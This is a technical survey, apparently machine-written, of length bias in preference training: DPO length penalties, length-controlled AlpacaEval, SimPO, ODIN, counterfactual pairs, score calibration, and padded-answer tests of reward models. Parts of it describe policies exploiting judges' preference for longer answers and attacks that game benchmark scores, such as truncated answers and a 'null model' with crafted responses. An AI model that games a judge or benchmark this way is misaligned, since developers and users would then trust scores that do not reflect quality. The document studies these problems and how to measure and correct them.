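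At the same $\beta$, the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers rose slightly on conversations and fell slightly on summaries, with neither change statistically significant. The comparison at equal length is more informative. Policies with a small $\beta$ and a length term wrote answers about as long as those of policies with $\beta = 0.5$ and no length term, but their win rates were higher by close to 20% on conversations and 15% on summaries. A strong KL penalty also keeps answers short, but it holds back useful changes too. (The paper gives the summary values of $\alpha$ as 0.2 and 0.5 in one place and 0.02 and 0.05 in another. The smaller pair is more plausible, since at 0.5 a difference of ten tokens would already add 5 inside the brackets.)

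On the conversations, at $\beta = 0.1$, plain DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate peaked at that point, and further training only increased the length and the distance from the reference model. With the length term, the win rate kept improving over two passes and ended higher, with answers almost half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that plain DPO quickly gains wins from a judge that favours long answers and then fails to learn subtler features.

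DPO doesn't always lengthen answers this much. When Park and colleagues trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, on the UltraFeedback dataset, the average answer grew only from 252 to 276 tokens, or to 269 with the length term. The average scores on MT-Bench were almost identical, at 6.48 and 6.50.

To find the cause, the researchers examined the implicit reward. It had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on answers the trained policies generated, even for policies trained with the length term. They conclude that DPO's reward, like PPO's, becomes unreliable on answers unlike those that people compared.

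These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. When a policy samples its own tokens, the expected log ratio at each step is a KL divergence, which is never negative. The sum therefore tends to grow with length even if training changed only the policy's tone. Some of the correlation comes from summing over more tokens, so the doubled answer length is better evidence of a problem.

### Judges that also favoured length

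Anyone who used a language model to judge these policies could easily have mistaken wordiness for quality. Park and colleagues cite an earlier study of 13-billion-parameter models, in which win rates as judged by GPT-4 correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in a model's answers. Better models may also write more, but with a correlation that high, win rates can hardly separate quality from length.

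The benchmark AlpacaEval shows the effect more directly. A version of GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed GPT-4 Turbo baseline, and the model's score is its win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) changed only the requested level of detail. The baseline model won 22.9% of the time against its own standard answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first because people showed a similar preference, but once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, models could gain more from length than human preferences would justify.

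A judge's bias can also enter training when developers use the judge to label preference pairs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-4o with DPO on pairs labelled by a simple rule based on model size. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer on average and did poorly on the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval, probably because of the extra length.

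Some current judges still favour longer answers, but this varies with the judge and the test. *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes pairs in which one answer is an expanded version of the other. Llama and two judges labelled Pro and Flash preferred the expanded version, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude leaned towards the shorter one (−0.12) and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer was truncated, all five usually chose the complete one. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) also finds that some judges that handle images as well as text strongly prefer wordier versions of the same answer.

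By contrast, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a verbosity bias below 0.011 on MT-Bench for all 21 of its judges and suggests that the problem has shrunk considerably. It used one set of judging instructions and one measure of length difference, and it warns against generalising. Pairs that hold the substance fixed test length bias more directly, so the small numbers don't justify assuming that a new judge is neutral about length.

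### The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues wanted to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They first fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, it predicts the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer $z_m$ to the baseline's answer $z_b$:

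$$\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\operatorname{len}(z_m) - \operatorname{len}(z_b)}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ represents the model's general advantage over the baseline. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the verdicts depend on length. The formula divides the length difference by its standard deviation $s$ and applies tanh, which levels off, so the thousandth extra word matters less than the first. The last term adjusts for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline, where $\gamma_x$ is the instruction's difficulty.

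A joint regression over all models on the leaderboard first estimates the difficulties $\gamma_x$. With these fixed, a separate regression for each model estimates its remaining coefficients, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores. The length-controlled win rate is the predicted probability of a win with the length term set to zero, averaged over all 805 instructions.

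Suppose a model has a general disadvantage of −0.4 and a length coefficient of 1, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If we ignore the instruction term, the length term adds $\tanh(1) = 0.76$, and the predicted win rate is $\sigma(0.36)$, or 59%. Without the length term it is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%, so the model wins because its answers are longer.

After the correction, the baseline model's score ranged only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were fairly short, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. A DPO-trained Mistral model that used best-of-16 sampling and wrote almost twice as much fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena increased from 0.94 to 0.98, although the bootstrap $p$-value of 0.07 leaves some doubt about the improvement.

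If a model's longer answers really are better, the length term absorbs some of that quality, and the correction removes that part of the quality by setting the term to zero. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing answers as though they had equal length is a simplifying assumption.

### Gaming the corrected score

A model's developers could also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues tested this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers lost, but the regression attributed the losses to their length, so the corrected win rate, which is the one predicted at equal length, was 25.9%, compared with a raw win rate of 3.7%. Adding a penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

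*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) notes that it was not yet clear whether models could still game the new length-controlled score. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) shows that a deliberate attack can. Its "null model" gives the same crafted, irrelevant response to every instruction and reaches a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. The attack targets the judge rather than the length correction, so it doesn't show that ordinary models gain by padding. But it does mean that a high length-controlled win rate doesn't prove that a model's answers are good when its developers have optimised for the benchmark.

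An alternative is to state the desired length in the prompt. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* adds a word limit to each AlpacaEval prompt and counts any answer over the limit as a loss. One version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49% of the time. For training, the paper creates preference pairs in which the prompt sets a limit between the lengths of the two answers, so the shorter answer is preferred even where the original judge preferred the longer one. The policy then learns to adapt its length to the request, whereas Park and colleagues' term applies the same penalty per token to every prompt.

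### Dividing the reward by length

Another approach replaces the sum over tokens with an average. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also dropped the reference model and used the policy's average log probability per token as the reward:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x, y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

Their loss also includes a target margin $\gamma$ by which the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected one's. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates, in per cent, for four starting models with seven or eight billion parameters.

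| Method | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| DPO with Park and colleagues' length term | 17.4 | 27.3 | 17.6 | 41.1 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| SimPO without division by length | 11.9 | 19.1 | not tested | not tested |

The length term made little difference to DPO in these tests. SimPO did better throughout, but it differs from DPO in three ways, so its lead can't be credited to division by length alone. Removing only the division from SimPO, which isolates its effect, led to long, repetitive text and a large fall in win rate. This result exaggerates what division would do for DPO. Log probabilities are negative, so in SimPO, which has no reference model, 50 tokens at −1 each would sum to −50 without division, and 200 tokens to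 −200. DPO subtracts the reference model's log probability, which removes most of that difference, and Meng and colleagues point out that this partly counteracts length bias.

They also measured the correlation between an answer's length and its average log probability, which was 0.82 for SimPO without division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. These correlations are poor predictors of how long the policies' answers are. The Llama 3 instruct model's answers averaged 1,899 characters before preference training, 1,837 after DPO and 1,825 after SimPO.

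Developers can instead keep the reference model and divide DPO's log ratio by the answer's length. In the earlier example, the 50-token and 200-token answers would then both average 0.02 per token and receive equal rewards. If the short answer averaged 0.06, it would receive the higher reward, whereas summing would favour the long answer, with 4 against 3.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, uses this length-normalised loss for its 7B and 32B models, with $\beta = 5$. Dividing by length makes this value comparable to the usual 0.1, since each token has a weight of 0.1 in a 50-token answer and 0.025 in a 200-token one. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applies the same loss to several other open models, and *Limite 1B* (2026) uses it with $\beta = 5$. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) adopts it because a policy could otherwise fit its 447 style pairs by length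 alone. The summed version is still used. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats it as the standard setting and divides by length for its Olmo experiment.

*Limite 1B* claims that dividing by length removes the bias, but it removes only the part that comes from adding up tokens. If judges preferred longer answers, the policy can still learn that preference from the pairs. Averaging also dilutes local errors, so one wrong date in a 200-token answer counts a quarter as much as the same error in a 50-token answer. Because the KL penalty is a sum over tokens, the averaged reward also no longer follows from the objective that justified DPO.

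*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) directly tests division by length on a DPO variant that weights some tokens more than others. Adding the division clearly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical questions. The paper's explanation is that division weakens the KL penalty and makes the policy maximise reward per token at the expense of total reward. Some of the drop may come from the benchmarks, since neither corrects for length. Meng and colleagues had already suspected that Arena-Hard favours long answers, because a method whose answers were 50% longer than SimPO's sometimes beat SimPO on that benchmark.

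## Repairs that remove length from the score

Penalizing the policy for each token or dividing its reward by length changes how the policy learns but leaves the reward model biased. The same bias then affects best-of-N sampling and preference labelling done with that model. Several groups have therefore tried to remove the effect of length from the score itself, some by training the reward model differently and others by correcting the scores it outputs.

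The simplest correction subtracts a fixed penalty from the score for each token or character. Reward models have different score scales, so a penalty that overwhelms one model's scores may barely affect another's. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) subtracted 0.001 points per character from the scores of eight reward models, which they used to rank 184 language models. The ranking's correlation with the length-controlled AlpacaEval leaderboard barely changed with Eurus-RM-7b, from 0.868 to 0.869, but fell from 0.893 to 0.718 with internlm2-7b-reward. The right penalty also depends on how much the answers differ in length, so developers have to tune it for each reward model and each set of answers.

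### A separate output for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, give the reward model a place to put its preference for length, and then throw that part away. Shen and colleagues had used a second, smaller model for this purpose. ODIN needs only a second output, so that its last layer produces a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$ in place of a single number. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to their sum:

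$$-\log \sigma\big(r_Q(x, y_c) + r_L(x, y_c) - r_Q(x, y_r) - r_L(x, y_r)\big).$$

This loss doesn't determine which output should reflect length. An additional term does:

$$\big|\rho(r_Q, \operatorname{len})\big| - \rho(r_L, \operatorname{len}),$$

where $\rho$ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation across all the answers in a training batch. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the length score rises exactly in line with length and the quality score has no linear relation to it. The researchers also penalise any overlap between the two outputs' weights, so that the outputs draw on different directions in the model's internal state. A model could satisfy both conditions by setting the quality output's weights to zero, and normalising the weights prevents this.

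Suppose a 200-token answer beat a 100-token answer, and the trained model scores the longer one 1.5 points higher, with 1.0 from the quality output and 0.5 from the length output. Together, the two outputs predict an 82% preference for the longer answer. Without the length output, the remaining 1.0-point gap predicts 73%. The length output acts like a control variable in a regression, accounting for choices that length can explain and that the quality output would otherwise have to fit.

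Chen and colleagues started from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and trained ODIN on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. On the test pairs, the quality score's correlation with length was −0.03, and accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model.

Breaking down the accuracy suggests that the repair was less successful. The judges had preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. On those pairs, accuracy fell from 86.8% with the ordinary reward model to 82.4% with ODIN, while on the pairs where the judges had preferred the shorter answer, it rose from 39.3% to 45.4%. These figures imply that the ordinary model scored the longer answer higher in about 78% of all pairs, and ODIN in about 73%. ODIN therefore still clearly tended to pick the longer answer, even though the correlation between its scores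 and length was nearly zero. Prompt offsets can produce this combination, as a small example below will show.

Training with ODIN produced better policies. Chen and colleagues trained many policies, using PPO or a simpler algorithm called ReMax, and had GPT-4 compare their answers to 300 prompts with the starting model's. Because GPT-4 might favour long answers, the researchers plotted the results against average answer length and compared the best policies at each length. Those trained with ODIN did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model at every average length from 210 tokens upwards (the starting model averaged 220). The comparison was demanding because training with the ordinary model also used length penalties, limits on extreme rewards and a larger search over settings.

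Eight college students also compared ODIN's policies with policies of similar answer length trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. They preferred ODIN's, by a margin that grew with answer length.

### Pairs that hold length or content fixed

From correlation alone, a reward model can't learn whether a long answer won because of its length or its content. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, therefore change the training pairs. They call the new pairs counterfactual because each approximates an answer that might have existed, with either the same content in fewer words or different content in the same number of words.

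They began with 699,000 preference pairs from seven sources, kept those in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, and sampled 50,000. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote the answers in two ways. In content-fixed rewrites, it added or removed filler and repetition until the answer was about as long as the other one in its pair. In length-fixed rewrites, it removed or replaced details but kept the length about the same. A classifier checked whether each rewrite had preserved or changed the meaning as intended, and about 938,000 rewritten pairs passed.

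The content-fixed rewrites can also test for length bias. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. Let A′ be A's content at B's length. If the model prefers B to A′, its preference has flipped although the content is supposedly the same. Kim and colleagues call a pair length-biased if more than half of such comparisons flip. By this rule, 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%) were length-biased for the reward model they tested.

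Each length-biased pair yields two kinds of new training pairs. One kind marks B as better than A′, because A beat B only on length. The other marks A as better than A″, a version of A with the same length but worse content. Removing duplicates left 412,286 pairs.

No person judged these pairs, which is the weakest point of the design. The label on B and A′ depends on the reward model's change of preference and is correct only if shortening A removed nothing of value. If the rewrite dropped an exception the reader needed, the preference might change for a good reason, and the new label would train the reward model to ignore the exception. The classifier reduces this risk but can't rule it out.

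The table compares the original reward model, a version of ODIN that Kim and colleagues built on the same 3-billion-parameter base model, and the original after full retraining on the new pairs. RewardBench is a test set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The next column gives the share of Chatbot Arena votes that the reward model predicted correctly, counting only votes in which people preferred a much shorter answer. The last three columns give win rates against Llama-2-7B-chat and answer length in characters for a policy trained with PPO on each reward model.

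| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | Accuracy where people chose the shorter answer | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before PPO) | – | – | 17.0% | 25.7% | 2,061 |
| Original | 48.6% | 24.9% | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| ODIN | 49.6% | 46.3% | 12.2% | 11.3% | 1,026 |
| Retrained on counterfactual pairs | 50.6% | 49.3% | 37.2% | 32.6% | 1,118 |

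People had preferred the shorter answer in all of the Chatbot Arena pairs, but the original model chose the longer one in three out of four. After retraining, it chose the shorter one about half the time. It no longer favoured longer answers in these pairs, but it had not learned to recognise what people liked about the shorter ones. Retraining only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA that takes less compute, had no effect. The model still chose the shorter answer in only 24.8% of pairs.

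Kim and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't harm general performance, but the RewardBench scores can't support this. On average, all three models are close to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. The original model did better than guessing on ordinary chat questions, with 71.8% accuracy, but retraining reduced this to 49.1%. Gains elsewhere, such as from 33.4% to 52.9% on safety questions, kept the average from falling.

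The policy results are harder to dismiss, because brevity alone can't explain them. The ODIN policy wrote equally short answers and lost nearly nine comparisons in ten. The pairs of A and A″ may have trained the reward model to detect missing or wrong details, which would help a policy even if the model still ranked RewardBench's answers poorly. ODIN's low result also shows how much such a repair can depend on the base model and the training data, since Chen and colleagues had found clear improvements with a larger model.

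### A curve in place of a straight line

ODIN penalises a linear relation between score and length, and subtracting a fixed amount per token removes one. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that the real relation is nonlinear. Suppose a reward model's bias rises steadily from zero to one point over an answer's first 100 tokens and then stays constant. Subtracting 0.005 points per token would leave half of the bias in place up to 100 tokens. It would also lower the score of a 200-token answer by half a point relative to a 100-token answer, although the bias was the same for both.

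FiMi-RM first trains an ordinary reward model and lets it acquire a length bias. It then trains a small network to predict the reward model's score from an answer's length alone. The small network's loss is the negative of the absolute correlation between its predictions and the reward model's scores, so it learns the shape of the relation between length and score but not its scale. In the last stage, the reward model continues to train on the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. The two models alternate, training for eight steps each, so that the small network can track changes in the reward model's bias.

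The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that it was much flatter, and in some cases it fell slightly. Zhao and colleagues plotted reward against length for several reward models and left the vertical axes without numbers because the size of a reward can't be compared between models.

They tested the method with two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, and 30,000 comparisons from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. They then used each reward model either to choose the best of eight answers or to relabel 8,000 preference pairs for DPO. The table gives the length-controlled percentage win rate against the starting policy, with the average answer length in tokens in brackets.

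| Reward model | Qwen, best-of-8 | Qwen, DPO | Gemma, best-of-8 | Gemma, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3 (148) | 58.6 (254) | 62.9 (179) | 57.4 (267) |
| Fixed charge for length | 69.2 (144) | 57.7 (227) | 62.7 (158) | 57.8 (250) |
| ODIN | 71.4 (115) | 58.9 (244) | 63.5 (168) | 58.0 (214) |
| Fitted curve | 72.6 (125) | 62.2 (174) | 66.7 (123) | 59.5 (189) |

The fitted curve has the highest win rate in every column, though some of its leads are small. With AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of almost two points, which is about the size of the gain for Gemma with DPO. The reductions in length are clearer, at 16% to 31%.

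The judges preferred the longer answer in about 58% of the test pairs. The ordinary Qwen reward model scored the longer answer higher in roughly 65% of pairs, and the corrected one did so in roughly 57%. For Gemma, the share fell from about 69% to 54%. Overall accuracy hardly changed with Qwen (70.1% before, 69.8% after) and rose by about one percentage point with Gemma. The corrected models' rates are thus fairly close to the judges' rate, which was not the case for ODIN on its OpenAssistant pairs.

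### Calibrating scores after training

All three of these methods require access to the reward model's training. Huang and colleagues work only with its scores. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends on length alone, and they estimate the bias as follows:

1. Score every answer in a dataset and record its length in characters.
2. For any given length, select a fixed fraction of the answers, those closest to it in length, and give the nearest ones the most weight.
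3. Fit a straight line to the selected scores by weighted regression and take its value at the given length. Repeating this at every length produces a smooth curve.
4. Reduce the weight of answers whose scores lie far from the curve, then fit it again, several times over.
5. Subtract the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's score, and use the remainder.

Suppose the curve is at 1.0 for 400 characters and 2.0 for 1,200. If a 400-character answer to a prompt scores 1.6 and a 1,200-character answer scores 2.3, the raw scores favour the long answer by 0.7. Subtracting the curve's values leaves 0.6 and 0.3, so the adjusted scores favour the short answer by 0.3. The short answer is unusually good for its length, while the long one is only a little better than other answers as long.

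The procedure calibrated 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor, and a few hundred scored answers were enough for a usable curve. It adapts to the reward model's scale because the curve is in the same units as the scores. When Huang and colleagues applied it to 33 reward models on RewardBench, the average score rose by 3.11 points, the largest gain was 9.22, and the worst result was a loss of about one point. (In one sentence, the paper attributes the 3.11 to a version that also includes a fixed penalty, but its chart shows 2.29 for that version.) The calibration reversed more choices for models with a stronger preference for length.

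Calibration made the reward models' ranking of 184 language models less sensitive to instructions to be brief or wordy. When only these instructions changed, a model's win rate under Eurus-RM-7b varied by 37.8% before calibration and 11.8% after, while the fixed length penalty left the variation at 37.8%. Calibrating GPT-4's judgments on AlpacaEval raised their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.927 to 0.974. Dubois and colleagues' regression reached 0.975, but it requires knowing which model wrote each answer and which instruction the answer was for.

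The last test used the calibrated scores to label data for DPO. The policy generated five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a preference pair. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates in per cent, with average length in characters in brackets. FsfairX and GRM are the two reward models.

| Labels from | Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | Llama 3 8B, GRM | Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | Gemma 2 9B, GRM |
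|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 23.9 (1,967) | 23.9 (1,967) | 47.0 (1,521) | 47.0 (1,521) |
| Original scores | 41.8 (2,404) | 41.0 (2,438) | 62.8 (2,365) | 63.2 (2,106) |
| Fixed charge for length | 50.0 (1,989) | 48.4 (1,996) | 67.5 (1,491) | 66.3 (1,426) |
| Calibrated scores | 51.4 (1,867) | 50.5 (1,858) | 69.5 (1,798) | 70.5 (1,780) |

Calibration gained 7 to 10 points over the original scores, but the fixed length penalty alone achieved much of that gain, and calibration beat it by 1.4 to 4.2 points. All the DPO policies did worse than their starting models on eight other benchmarks, and both corrections made the drop smaller. For Gemma with GRM, the average fell from 63.7 to 55.3 with the original scores and to 58.3 with the calibrated ones.

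These experiments used a fixed set of labelled answers. In PPO or GRPO, the policy keeps changing the lengths it produces, so a curve fitted at the start may not hold later. Chen and colleagues point out that length penalties have the same problem, because the relation between reward and length shifts as the policy changes. A developer could refit the curve during training with little computation, but Huang and colleagues' DPO results don't show how well this would work.

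### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

Calibration removes the correlation between score and length almost by construction. On RewardBench, the average size of that correlation across the 33 reward models fell from 0.293 to 0.023. But Huang and colleagues fit one curve to answers from many prompts, and a correlation pooled across prompts can differ greatly from the correlation among answers to the same prompt.

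Take two prompts with two answers each. The answers to prompt A are 100 and 200 tokens long and score 2 and 1. The answers to prompt B are 300 and 400 tokens long and score 6 and 5. For each prompt the shorter answer scores higher, so the within-prompt correlation is −1. The pooled correlation is +0.76, because prompt B has both the longer answers and the higher scores. Four points are too few for a local regression, but a straight line is enough to show what calibration does:

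| Prompt | Length | Score | Value of the fitted line | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| A | 200 | 1 | 2.8 | −1.8 |
| B | 300 | 6 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| B | 400 | 5 | 5.6 | −0.6 |

The remainders have a pooled correlation of exactly zero with length. But the shorter answer to each prompt now scores 2.4 points higher than the longer one, up from 1 point before the calibration. The gap grew because the calibration corrected for a bias towards long answers, when the reward model already favoured short ones.

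Prompt offsets cause the gap between the two correlations. Subtracting 4 from both of prompt B's scores doesn't change any predicted preference, but the scores become 2, 1, 2 and 1, and the pooled correlation becomes −0.45. The fitted line now slopes gently downwards, and subtracting it reduces the shorter answer's lead to 0.8. Two reward models that predict the same preference for every pair can therefore receive opposite corrections. Some of the difference between prompts may be real, but the preference data can't show how much.

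Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found the same problem in practice. They retested Huang and colleagues' calibration on five reward models, four of them among the strongest available, by having each choose the best of many answers. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the pooled correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but the within-prompt correlations did not shrink in the same way. After calibration, all four leading models favored shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias, whichever direction that had been.

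On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known solutions, all five models preferred longer answers after calibration. For the four leading models, the within-prompt correlation between length and score was larger than before. A likely reason is that harder problems need longer solutions and get lower scores, so the pooled curve slopes downwards, and subtracting it favours longer answers.

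Calibration had a mixed effect on the chosen answers. It lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval for two reward models and raised it for two others. On GSM8K, where correctness doesn't depend on a judge's taste, one reward model's choices became 3.6 percentage points less accurate. *One Bias After Another* (2026), which reports the same retest, explains that the pooled figure is the wrong one to use here because best-of-N compares only the candidates for one prompt, so only a length preference among those candidates can affect the choice.

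Huang and colleagues' gains on RewardBench are also within prompts, because each test item compares two answers to the same prompt. The two sets of results don't contradict each other. If a reward model strongly favours long answers to the same prompt, a pooled curve will include that preference, and subtracting the curve will help. If the curve mostly reflects differences between prompts, subtracting it can create or strengthen a length preference, which may be what happened in the retest. The source of the answers may also matter. Huang and colleagues' AlpacaEval ranking used 184 models, whose answers to the same prompt differ widely in length. Samples from a single policy tend to be closer in length, so more of the variation comes from the prompts.

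The repairs made during training are open to the same error because ODIN and FiMi-RM both compute their correlations over batches that mix prompts. Suppose the 100- and 200-token answers to prompt A score 1 and 2, and the 300- and 400-token answers to prompt B score 0.5 and 1.5. The pooled correlation is zero, but the longer answer to each prompt scores one point higher. During training, a reward model with an ordinary length bias could reach this state by lowering its offset for prompts with long answers, which would not raise the Bradley-Terry loss. ODIN's results fit this pattern, since its correlation was −0.03 but it scored the longer answer higher in 73% of pairs. Chen and colleagues' figures show that the near-zero correlation was not evidence of neutrality, though they don't prove that offsets were the cause.

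The remedy is to subtract each prompt's average from both the scores and the lengths before estimating the effect of length. In the first example, this gives a slope of −0.01 points per token, and removing it gives the two answers to each prompt equal scores. Lamparth and colleagues define a centred correction that prompt offsets can't affect. It needs several answers per prompt, which best-of-N and GRPO already produce. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), which adds a causal penalty to reward-model training, checks its repair in a similar way, by sampling 50 answers to each prompt and comparing their ranking with their length. The repair in *One Bias After Another*, which removes a length direction inside the network, left an average within-prompt correlation of 0.035, compared with 0.116 for calibration.

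### When length is a sign of quality

Even a within-prompt correlation of zero may be the wrong target, because longer answers are sometimes better. Zhao and colleagues concede this about their own method, noting that people often rate thorough explanations with evidence above brief, vague ones, and that some users explicitly ask for detail. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* argues that long answers win largely because they contain more information. If so, a reward model that scores them higher is at least partly correct.

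The objection applies most directly to Huang and colleagues' method, which assumes that the expected difference in true quality between two answers is zero whatever their lengths. If 100 extra tokens usually add content worth 1.0 points, and the reward model adds 0.3 points for the length itself, the fitted curve rises by 1.3 points. An answer whose extra 100 tokens contain a useful caveat worth 0.6 points would then score 0.9 points more than the version without the caveat. Calibration would subtract 1.3 points, leaving the longer answer 0.4 points behind when it should be 0.6 points ahead.

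Huang and colleagues allow for such cases with a constant that sets how much of the curve to subtract. In the example, subtracting 23% of it would remove only the 0.3 points of bias. But a developer can't work out this percentage from the scores, because rewarding content and rewarding length both make the scores rise with length. Lamparth and colleagues draw a related distinction between corrections that are merely too strong, which a developer can scale down, and corrections that remove something informative about quality, which scaling generally doesn't repair.

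ODIN answers the objection mainly with empirical results. Discarding the length output reduced accuracy by 0.9 points, and the drop should have been larger if length had carried much information about quality that the rest of the answer didn't. In the human comparison at matched lengths, the answers were also better, not just shorter. Both results are reassuring, but the first is weaker than it looks because the quality output still gave the longer answer a higher score in most pairs. It may have kept the useful part of the length signal, the bias, or some of each.

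In principle, the counterfactual pairs address the objection best. They compare answers of equal length, so the reward model learns nothing from them about length itself, and a longer answer can still score higher for its content. Kim and colleagues' approach also matches the definition of length bias, which requires the substance to stay the same. Its success depends on the rewrites, and length and content are hard to separate when an extra example makes a point clearer without adding a fact. A program that preserves every fact may still remove the explanation a beginner needed.

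The appropriate length also depends on the prompt, which none of these corrections takes into account. A request for a capital city needs a one-word answer, while a request for a study plan needs several paragraphs. Bu and colleagues address this in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025). According to Zhao and colleagues, their method separates length from quality as ODIN does and adds a component that analyses the prompt and adjusts the weights in the reward accordingly. This addresses the problem more directly than a single curve for all prompts, but it adds another learned component that can make mistakes. Lamparth and colleagues count it among five published repairs for which true quality fell in at least one reported setting.

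## Five recent reward models tested with padded answers

*One Bias After Another*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, uses padded answers to test five reward models for length bias. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and share a training recipe but start from different base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B). The Llama version led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time of the tests. The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), also builds on Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth is OpenAssistant's 2023 reward model, which builds on DeBERTa, an older language model, and was trained without a specific correction for length.

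### Three answers to each question

The questions came from GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each question 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be two to three times as long or more, adding explanation and context without changing the result. These padded solutions averaged 477 words.

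For each question, each reward model compared the concise correct answer with an incorrect answer, then the padded correct answer with the same incorrect answer. Only the padding differs, so a reward model without length bias should pick the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. A model that is poor at arithmetic will pick many incorrect answers, but padding shouldn't change how many. Because the test counts how often the correct answer scores higher than an incorrect answer to the same question, prompt offsets and score scales don't affect the percentages, and they can be compared across models.

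The test counts it as a mistake when a reward model scores a wrong answer above a right one because the right one is long. A padded solution can score lower than the original without counting as a mistake, since a reader may reasonably prefer the shorter one. One weakness is that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the padded versions and may have introduced errors. The paper describes a correctness check for the original solutions but none for the rewrites, so some of the rewrites' lower scores could have been justified.

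| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats incorrect | Padded correct answer beats incorrect | Effect of padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 points |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 points |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 points |

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the answers were about equally long. It had the highest accuracy of the five with padded answers, so a test that used only long correct solutions would have ranked it best at judging mathematics.

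The four newer models have the opposite bias. Padding lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy by 25 points. So on at least a quarter of the questions, this model scored the incorrect answer below the concise correct answer but above the padded correct one. The share could be higher, because padding may also have made some correct answers score above incorrect ones when their concise versions had not.

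The paper argues that the developers of the newer models overcorrected when they curated their training data to remove the preference for wordy answers. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the training data. The results suggest that training matters, since the AllenAI model and one of the Skywork models both build on Llama 3.1 8B, yet one lost 25 points from padding and the other lost 7.5. There may also be a cause specific to mathematics. If long, rambling solutions in the training pairs were often wrong, a reward model could have learned to score them lower. In that case, the penalty might not apply to letters or advice.

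### A penalty for padding and a positive correlation

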